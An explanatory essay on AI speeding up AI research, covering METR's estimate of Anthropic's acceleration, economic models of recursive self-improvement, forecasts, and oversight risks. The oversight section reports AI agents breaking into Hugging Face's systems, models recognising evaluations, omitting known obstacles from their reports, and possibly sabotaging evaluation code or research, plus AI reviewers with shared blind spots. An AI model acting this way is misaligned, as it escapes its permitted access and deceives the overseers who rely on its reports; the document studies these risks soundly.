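None of this shows that 12 is an accurate estimate, even for individuals. In METR's first trial, developers felt faster when they were slower, and METR cited its earlier research on such survey answers when it criticised Anthropic's February risk report. Self-reported gains were also high before the recent acceleration. A thread by the forum user wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic system card, a document published with a new model, in which heavy users reported a median gain of 2x and a mean gain of over 3x. The person quoted suspected that those numbers were inflated.

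### Whether other capability indices show an acceleration

Anthropic had reported faster progress before METR did. According to thezvi, the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at a factor of 1.5 or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. Anthropic finished training these models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October.

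The case for an acceleration is weaker with public models alone. thezvi considers it defensible to read their scores as a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after, although he is sceptical of that reading. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues that the internal models show an acceleration that people who see only public models would miss. The internal scores are the best evidence for that acceleration, but outsiders can't test the models, and a few recent scores strongly affect the slope of a one-year trend.

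Epoch AI's index tracks the best public model from any company. Its clearest acceleration came earlier, in April 2024, when the best score began rising 90% faster. Around that time, companies began developing reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and relying more on reinforcement learning. Epoch AI analyzed four measures and found that on three of them, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then growth roughly two to three times as fast. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

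The pace of AI progress nearly doubled in 2024, long before agents did much AI research, most likely because of new training methods. Another new method could double the pace again, so the timing of Anthropic's acceleration doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. METR's stronger evidence on the cause comes from data and interviews that are mostly not public.

Epoch estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI estimates growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the index, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is only 17% faster, and the two estimates cover different periods and use slightly different versions of the index.

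Anthropic's models could be improving much faster than Epoch's trend without the industry's best score rising as fast. Suppose the best score rises 14 points in a year, and a company that starts 10 points behind catches up in that time. Its models gain 24 points, 1.7 times the gain in the best score. METR's estimate is lower when all developers are included, which is consistent with some catching up of this kind but doesn't establish it as the cause.

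| Measurement | Compared with | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch, best public model after April 2024 | Earlier growth | 1.9 |
| OpenAI's own index, since August 2025 | Epoch's rate since late 2024 | about 1.2 |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 card | Anthropic's earlier growth | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 card | Anthropic's earlier growth | about 1.7 |
| METR, including unreleased Anthropic models | Anthropic's growth before October 2025 | 1.9 |
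| METR, models from all developers | Growth before October 2025 | 1.4 |

Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later rise from 23% to 46% is evidence against a general claim that its agents have stopped improving at research, but that evidence is weaker because the delegated tasks changed, and the two results may not cover the same work. Naam's warning against treating a capability index as a measure of research is more persuasive, because benchmarks have clear answers and his comparison of time horizons suggested that models do much worse on real work inside the companies.

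Revenue is an even less direct measure. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. The combined rate rose because Anthropic became a larger part of the total, which can happen without any company's growth speeding up.

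### The missing evidence and the replies to METR

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi.

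METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on unpublished evidence. But it warns that the public has to trust METR's judgment far more than people should on a question this important. Much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same access might reach a different estimate. The public can examine the argument from the AECI but can't check whether the other evidence supports it as strongly as METR believes.

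In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true factor might plausibly exceed 2, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

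METR concluded overall that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

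Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure precisely. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his full statement, which also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That reasoning is plausible, but McCandlish acknowledged that the cuts also protect a commercial advantage, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

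thezvi, an outside reader, found the result unsurprising and was puzzled that others were surprised. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the result. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

thezvi goes further and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's findings support that forecast only in part. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current one. It also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

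## Economic models of AI that speeds up AI research

In 1965 I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, published an argument that still shapes the debate over self-improving AI. If people built a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is one of those activities. A better machine could then design one better still, and so on. Good wrote, in a passage that CSET quotes, that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

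The conclusion also depends on the gains not shrinking too fast from one machine to the next. Suppose the first machine scores 10 points higher than its designers on some scale, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Improvement never stops, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. A shortage of chips may also slow progress, even if the machines are brilliant designers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make both objections in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their test is whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI keeps improving faster and faster even if the numbers of staff and chips stop growing. Self-sustaining acceleration could begin before AI does all the research, and it might not happen even once AI does.

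### What eight times as much code implies

When AI speeds up coding, the rest of the work limits how much faster research can go, which is known as the bottleneck rule or Amdahl's law. If a project has eight weeks of coding and eight weeks of other work, making coding eight times as fast cuts the total from sixteen weeks to nine, a speedup of 1.78 times. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take eight weeks, so the project could be at most twice as fast.

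Kwa argued in July 2026 that the rule in this strict form can't describe Anthropic. The rule assumes every project needs a fixed amount of code. A researcher who finishes 1.78 times as many projects would then write 1.78 times as much code, and never more than twice as much. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much. They must have found uses for the extra code, and if they spend their time sensibly, that code is worth at least as much as anything else they could have done with the time.

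To put a number on this, Kwa uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which research output is

(amount of code)^p × (amount of other work)^(1 − p)

Here *p* is the share of time that coding took before AI. If *p* is one half and the other work doesn't change, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research. One half is roughly the median answer people gave him.

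The Cobb-Douglas function makes a particular assumption about how well code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, and the strict bottleneck rule applies. At σ = 1 the formula is Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values one kind of work easily replaces the other. Kwa worked out what eight times as much code would imply at different values:

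| σ | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | | |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column hardly changes with σ. If extra code is of little use, people would write eight times as much only if code had become extremely fast to write, which would leave them a lot of time for other work. If extra code is very useful, a smaller speed-up in coding would lead them to write that much. The stability is partly luck, because the answer depends least on σ when code output has grown about 7.4-fold, which is close to 8.

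AI probably helps less with code in which mistakes have serious consequences. When Kwa allows for this, he estimates 2.3 to 2.7 times, with a central estimate of about 2.5.

The replies concern how much the extra lines are worth, since AI may use more lines for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain in research output to about twofold. Kwa answers that code per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level in about half a year, while his impression is that the newest models are not much wordier than the previous ones.

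People also use AI to write code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching a long-running agent and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. Coding may also have become more fun, which would undermine the assumption that people spend their time sensibly. If AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and half of what remains is nearly worthless, an eightfold increase in code shrinks to 2.7-fold, and research output grows by a factor of only 1.6. Much of the new code may also belong to products that Anthropic sells. Kwa's argument is a good reason to reject the strict bottleneck rule, but whether output more than doubled depends on the quality of code that outsiders can't see.

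Making researchers more productive speeds up a company's research by a smaller factor, because the company also needs chips. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research is labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. Researchers who get 2.83 times as much done then speed up research by 1.77 times, and doubling the pace would take a labour gain of about 3.5 times. (It is a coincidence that 1.77 is close to the bottleneck rule's 1.78.) Todd starts from a lower labour gain. He reports that earlier in 2026 Greenblatt put it at only about 1.6 times, when the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff was 4, and that a gain of 1.6 times would raise the overall pace by a factor of about 1.2.

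### When progress feeds on itself

A one-time speed-up, however large, is different from a feedback loop. To study the loop, economists adapt a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, defined so that a doubling halves the computing power needed to train a model of given ability. Cunningham and colleagues note that training a model to match GPT-2's accuracy in predicting text took about 700 times less computing in 2026 than in 2019, so by that measure A grew 700-fold. The model says that

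growth rate of A = constant × S^λ × A^(−β)

where S is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the effect of more effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort doubles the pace, and if researchers partly duplicate one another's work, λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) says how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the pace unless effort increases.

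With a fixed number of human researchers, progress slows whenever β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that find this pattern for software in general and for AI in particular, including work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought. In the past, companies kept up the pace by hiring more people and buying more chips.

Now suppose AI does the research. If A doubles, the same chips can run about twice as many AI researchers, so S grows in proportion to A. Replacing S with A in the formula gives a growth rate proportional to A^(λ − β). Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last.

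If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, each doubling takes 2^(−0.2), or 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 3 months, the second takes 2.6 and the third 2.3, and the full infinite series adds up to 3 / (1 − 0.87), or about 23 months. If β is 1.25 instead, each doubling takes 2^0.25, or 1.19, times as long as the one before.

| | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
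| Fifth doubling | 1.7 months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 3 months | 14 months |
| All of the first ten | 17 months | 30 months | 74 months |

In the first column, A becomes infinite after 23 months. This is impossible in reality, so one of the assumptions must fail before then. The model doesn't show which one, or how large A would get first. After ten doublings, the same chips would already achieve about a thousand times as much.

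All three cases assume full automation from the start, but their outcomes range from an explosion to a slowdown. Full automation of research is therefore not enough to establish Good's conclusion. The outcome depends on whether λ is larger than β, and in these examples a difference of 0.2 or 0.25 decides it.

### Experiments that need chips

In the model above, research effort consists only of thinking, but AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with nearly all the rest going into experiments and other training that never reached a product directly.

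Suppose effort follows Greenblatt's formula, with weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for computing power, and the number of chips is fixed. When A doubles, AI labour doubles, but effort rises only by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. With λ at 1 and β at 0.8, each doubling takes 2^(0.8 − 0.55), or 1.19, times as long as the last. Progress therefore slows down, although the same values of λ and β produced explosive growth when effort did not depend on chips.

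Even that formula may overstate the acceleration, because it lets unlimited labour make up for any shortage of chips. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, is below 1, total research effort has a ceiling when the stock of chips is fixed. With equal weights on the two inputs, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double total effort at σ = 0.5, raise it 16-fold at σ = 0.8, or raise it 512-fold at σ = 0.9. Forecasts therefore need a precise value of σ, since the feedback loop would barely affect a company with a ceiling of 2 but could produce a very large acceleration at a company with a ceiling of 512.

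In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how readily AI companies can substitute computing power for researchers, based on how many more chips companies buy when chips become cheaper relative to salaries. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether useful experiments need more computing power as final training runs get larger.

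If final training runs become ten times as large, a company can still test as many ideas as before with the same chips, provided small experiments still show which ideas work. But if an experiment must be a tenth the size of the final run to be informative, the company can test only a tenth as many ideas, and extra AI researchers will spend their time waiting. Anson Ho and Whitfill argued in the title of their 2025 article for Epoch AI that the debate "needs experiments".

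People who expect a software explosion, the possibility that Eth and Davidson examined, reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so fixed chips can run more of them. They add that more capable AI might pick better experiments, or learn more from each one. AI researchers could then contribute more than one would expect from their number, and S could grow faster than A. Cunningham and colleagues think nobody knows the right formula for combining people, AI and chips, because it depends on the "returns to intelligence", which researchers understand poorly.

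Chips also matter for the final training run. The usual formula sets capability equal to A × T, where A measures how good the software is and T is the computing power used for training, so better software can fully replace more chips. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software has improved by about 2.5 times a year for the largest models and only 1.5 times for small ones. Many improvements seem to help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme alternative, in which capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T. If A and T are both 100, either formula gives 10,000. If automated research then raises A to 1,000, the usual formula gives 100,000, but the alternative still gives 10,000 until the company buys more chips.

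Gundlach's result may also reflect companies' incentives. Companies have been buying more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for ideas that suit large models. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of ideas and find them.

### Estimating λ and β

Researchers can't observe λ or β directly, but they can estimate λ/β from growth rates. If software has improved at a steady pace, growth in effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. This method works only while the pace is steady, and a feedback loop would end that steady pace.

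Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort triples each year. Headcount at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. For software they also choose a tripling, which gives a ratio of exactly 1, the borderline case in the table above. Other published estimates of software progress give very different ratios:

| Estimated yearly improvement in software | What it covers | λ/β if effort triples yearly |
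|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | General training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | General training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | General training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 |

The growth of effort is also uncertain. Headcounts include salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and nobody outside the companies knows how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI agents. OpenAI says the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If this means total effort has been growing faster than threefold, the ratio is lower than it appears.

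Companies could fill some of these gaps. The ideal test would randomly vary how much staff and computing power research teams get, but it would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. If doubling either one alone hardly helps but doubling both does, researchers and chips are poor substitutes for each other. The answers would be opinions, but they would come from people whose job includes choosing between the two.

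### A threshold of 15% per point

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so S doesn't simply grow in step with A. Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop in three parts instead, and acceleration sustains itself if

(λ/β) × (effort gained per point of capability) × (points gained from better software) > 1

A point is one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first part is set to 1. The third is estimated from how scores rise with training computing, assuming that better software has the same effect as more chips. This gives 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement in software, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The second part must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

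At the threshold, each point makes research 15% more productive. The 4.5 points from a doubling of software then roughly double research effort, which is just enough to make the next doubling as quick as the last. For example, if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the loop would sustain itself.

The actual productivity gain per point is the hardest part to estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code, when it was still unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In early 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold. This estimate mixes two models, because the engineers were describing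 Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, in which case the true gain per point would be even lower.

At 9% per point, a doubling of software raises effort by a factor of about 1.5. If staff and chips stayed fixed, each doubling would then take roughly a third longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops were getting stronger but were not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration.

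That conclusion depends heavily on the first part. If software improves tenfold a year, λ/β is 2.1 instead of 1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, below 9%. The same survey answer would then count as evidence that the loop already sustains itself. Two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers matter and how much better the data would have to be.

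Even a loop above the threshold might not stay there. Suppose training needs two processes that cost 50 units each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one ten times cheaper lowers the total from 100 to 55, and making it a hundred times cheaper lowers the total only to 50.5. Some improvements also have a natural limit. For example, a kernel that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Either constraint would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that help pick apples. The agents take the low-hanging fruit, and their early successes may be a poor guide to how they will do with the rest.

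Revenue creates a slower feedback loop, in which better models bring in more money to buy chips, which companies use to build still better models. This is already happening at individual companies, though they have paid for much of their growth with investors' money rather than revenue. The calculation of the 15% threshold leaves this loop out, so the total feedback is somewhat stronger than it suggests.

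### What METR's finding changes

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published their estimate of what would happen if staff and chip numbers stopped growing. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Both results can be right, because METR measured a company whose staff and chip numbers were still growing quickly.

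*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback loop with a number like the reproduction number epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the effect of each improvement fades. The paper argues that fast progress does not by itself show that the number is above 1, because something else can be driving that progress. A company can also pass 1 before any acceleration is visible.

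METR's finding makes the 9% figure look out of date. That figure is an average over more than a year, and the recent gain per point may be higher. Anthropic's staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5. If these polls are accurate, the doubling would meet the 15% threshold as long as the newer model scores no more than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5. Even then, the gain in individual productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs chips.

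*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backward from METR's twofold pace to what it implies about researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted report. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute grows no faster than before, software must improve three times as fast for the total pace to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

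Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in software progress, so a two- to threefold gain in software progress requires a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times to account for the easy ideas that Anthropic has used up in the meantime. She means the equivalent of every researcher thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast, which is worth much more than ten times as many researchers.

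Cotra's figure of ten is close to the staff's own 12. She calls this a surprisingly good match, but it is less impressive than it looks because her figure depends so much on the assumptions. By Greenblatt's formula, a 3.5-fold gain in labour would double the pace of research. Cotra's approach differs mainly because it also accounts for the computing power used for training, which was already growing and hasn't started growing faster.

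Her point about easy ideas matters more for the future. Suppose λ/β is 1, and software and effort have each been tripling every year. For software to keep improving twice as fast, or ninefold a year, effort would also have to grow ninefold a year. New staff and chips supply a threefold increase, so AI's contribution would have to triple every year to maintain the new pace. Progress would fall back towards its old rate if AI's contribution stopped growing, and would accelerate further if that contribution more than tripled each year.

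AI's contribution seems to have grown. Other causes may have helped start the acceleration, but METR attributes most of the extra speed in October 2026 to AI. One year is too short to tell a lasting rise from a temporary one. The next year of scores would be better evidence, particularly if computing power grows at a steady rate while the pace keeps rising.

### Assumptions that divide the experts

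Participants at CSET's workshop in July 2025 often talked past each other because they pictured automation differently. CSET describes four of these pictures.

In the first scenario, where λ is above β, AI does a growing share of the research, and each gain helps it take over more. The productivity boost grows from 20% to tenfold and then a hundredfold, and AI soon overcomes any remaining obstacle. In the second, where λ is below β, AI also takes over more of the work, but each round of research yields too little to keep the process going, and capabilities level off.

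People stay involved in the other two scenarios. In one, Amdahl's law limits the speedup because AI never becomes able to do certain work, such as planning a new research programme or running a data centre. In the other, which CSET calls the expanding pie, people keep discovering that progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it. In the bottleneck rule, this new work adds to the human share as AI takes over older work.

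The same evidence can fit forecasts of both slow and fast progress. In 2025, AI models still had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the screen and expect companies to improve it soon. A rising share of automated tasks is also ambiguous, because companies may be automating the tasks that are easiest to describe and check.

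One of CSET's proposed indicators might help test the "expanding pie" view. Researchers continuing to take on new kinds of work that AI can't do would support it, while researchers simply having less to do would count against it. Companies could track this by recording the tasks their researchers do each month, but it can't be measured with benchmark scores.

Experts also disagree about how automated AI research would affect other fields. Some workshop participants found it obvious that an AI able to do AI research could do most other things. Others thought it would need a lot of new data for each field, or would have to wait for slow trials in the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise economic output. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities in the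 near term. Mathematics and software might then advance very quickly while messier fields lagged.

### Forecasts

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in a METR study (median) | August 2025 | 20% chance that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 |
| Superforecasters in the same study | August 2025 | 8% chance of the same |
| Todd | 2026, before METR's report | Something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion in 3 to 4 years on current trends, or 1 to 2 if progress accelerates |
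| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation that assumes the acceleration compounds |

Effective compute is A × T. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast.

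These forecasts concern different events, so the dates can't be averaged. An AI that could build its successor alone might still do so slowly, as the model with β = 1.25 shows. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field, would require much more than the ability to build a successor. Cotra's date also depends on a condition that one year of data can't establish.

The most cautious estimates in the table are the oldest, and later evidence suggests they were too cautious. ECI scores rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If scores at Anthropic are rising twice as fast, its effective compute is probably growing about twice as fast too. That would be part of the way to the threefold increase that forecasters thought unlikely by 2029, but METR's estimate covers only Anthropic.

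People who expect slower progress still have good arguments. Even an automated researcher with excellent ideas would need computing to test them. The computing used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but electricity, money or the size of the economy will eventually limit that growth. If many software improvements help only at larger scale, software progress would then slow too. Politics may limit computing sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

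## What AI-assisted AI research means for safety and oversight

People oversee AI development by testing models, reviewing code and experiments, and deciding what to train and release. AI systems that do part of the research can weaken this oversight long before they can build a successor on their own, because people then have more to check and less time to check it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, raised this problem in a letter to the prime minister that became public on 30 November 2026. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the institute sees a danger even in partial automation of research.

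### Less time to test each model

Careful tests take weeks or months, and they don't get shorter when a company's models improve faster. If a company finishes a new model every six months and outside testers need two months to study it, their results describe the newest model for four months. If the company finishes a model every three months, the results are current for only one month. Anthropic is already close to this situation. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October, and Anthropic finished training three models between July and October.

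Some evidence also arrives only after release. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk, but it relied on later evidence and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's February risk report alone. If a model were more dangerous, waiting for such evidence would mean taking the risk before knowing how large it was.

Tests can also become less informative. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

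### More work than people can review

At the software company that set out to double its output, pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. AI research produces experiments, datasets and analyses as well as code. In its account of the AISI letter, Inc. Russia reports that the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of 2026. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September cost about twice as much as the researchers' pay, excluding shares.

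Suppose it takes six minutes to check an hour of agent work. A researcher could check four hours of work in 24 minutes, but 48 hours of work would take nearly five hours to check. The real burden probably grows more slowly, since agent hours include waiting and failed attempts that nobody needs to read. But the researcher's time is limited, so at some point people have to check only samples of the work or hand the checking to other AI systems.

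### AI that checks AI

AI review works less well when the reviewer misses the same faults as the author or the other reviewers. Suppose some code has 100 faults and an AI reviewer catches 90 of them. A second reviewer that also catches 90% would leave about one fault if its blind spots are unrelated to the first reviewer's, but all ten if they are the same. The code gets two approvals in both cases, so a manager who counts approvals can't tell them apart. Models from one company probably share more blind spots than models from different companies, because they learn from similar data.

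Reviewers also read the agent's own summary of its work. According to thezvi, OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on a task. A human or AI reviewer relying only on the summary would miss those obstacles.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour using an estimated $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's own models. They warned that relying on these models could weaken the investigation (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). Ajeya Cotra, one of the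 investigators, discussed what the incident means for training models that might help build their successors in an interview with Patel (2026, *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*).

### Faults that reach the next model

OpenAI describes how a model could corrupt research that later decisions depend on. The model might alter evaluation code or results, generate unsuitable training data, add vulnerabilities to research software, or mislead researchers about an experiment. In the passage thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns that such contributions "may look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm". If they get past automated checks and human review, they could undermine safety measures for future models.

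An honest mistake can spread in the same way. Suppose an agent writes a program that removes low-quality examples from the training data, and a bug makes it also remove conversations in which a model admits it couldn't finish a task. The next model then learns to admit failure less often. If developers use that model to build and check the data for its successor, it is less likely to report problems, including the original bug.

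AI models already produce training material for later models. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's agents build some of the company's training environments.

Faults in training can be common even at a leading company. In February 2026, Anthropic threw away three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after finding unwanted behaviour. A later internal review flagged problems in more than 10% of the model's active training environments, including badly configured tasks and opportunities to cheat, according to HotNews.ro's *Angajați ai celor mai mari companii de AI se tem că modelele*, which relays a report by Axios. People may have caused those faults, so the case is not evidence that AI corrupted its successor. Anthropic also caught the behaviour early, and the damage would be far greater if a company discovered such a fault after the model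 had helped to build the next one.

Whether faults accumulate depends on how well the checks between models catch them. If each round of checks has a 50% chance of catching a fault, the fault has a 12.5% chance of surviving three rounds. If each round has only a 10% chance of catching it, its chance of surviving three rounds rises to 73%.

### Strong models that outsiders haven't seen

In a letter described by Inc. Russia, AISI warns that AI companies increasingly use their most capable models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers may therefore find out late what the best models can do.

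The faster AI improves, the further outsiders fall behind when a company delays releasing a model. On Epoch's index, the best public score has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a model that a company keeps to itself for four months might be about 5 points ahead of what outsiders can test. At twice that pace, it would be about 9 points ahead. METR saw data on Anthropic's unreleased models, but only because Anthropic invited it.

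### What AI can do for safety research

The systems that add to reviewers' work can also help with alignment and security. For example, Anthropic's automated researchers beat the best ideas from a group of human researchers on all seven alignment problems where the two were compared.

Rikiya Takehi, a PhD student at MIT, and his collaborators reported in November that GPT-6 Astra could work directly on the weights of small models. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, Astra worked out from one model's weights that the model had learned to play the video game Pong. It also fixed a known bug in a small language model, which raised that model's score on a mathematics test sixfold. If this worked on large models, developers could look for hidden faults before they appear in a model's behaviour. But the models in these examples were thousands of times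 smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, suspects that Astra could do this only because it had learned from earlier experiments led by people.

Safeguards can also improve as models become more capable. OpenAI reported that in its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the company later found weaker resistance to jailbreaks in the GPT-6.2 models and had to adjust them.

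If AI speeds up safety research as much as the rest of AI research, each new model can have as much safety work behind it as the last one did. Laws, outside audits and public debate would still move at their old pace. AI may not help both kinds of research equally, because current agents do best on tasks that can be scored easily and reliably. It is much easier to measure whether a model makes up fewer claims on a benchmark than whether it is free of hidden faults that anyone will regret. It is still unclear how much of safety research can be scored this way.

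### What people still decide, and what slows research down

People also still make the largest decisions. According to Inc. Russia's account of the letter, over 90% of Anthropic's research work substantially involves AI, but Claude leads only 26% of it, and the company has recorded no fully autonomous process for developing new models. A manager can refuse to start a large training run without reading every experiment, so a few human decisions can still control a lot of automated work. But the manager needs trustworthy results, and agents increasingly prepare them.

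Slow steps may limit the pace as well. AISI acknowledges that progress could slow because computing power or new training data runs short, or because models can't interpret ambiguous results on their own. If a training run takes three months, testers have three months to study the previous model, no matter how quickly agents wrote the code. Security rules can also slow research, as they did for some of OpenAI's work on Astra.

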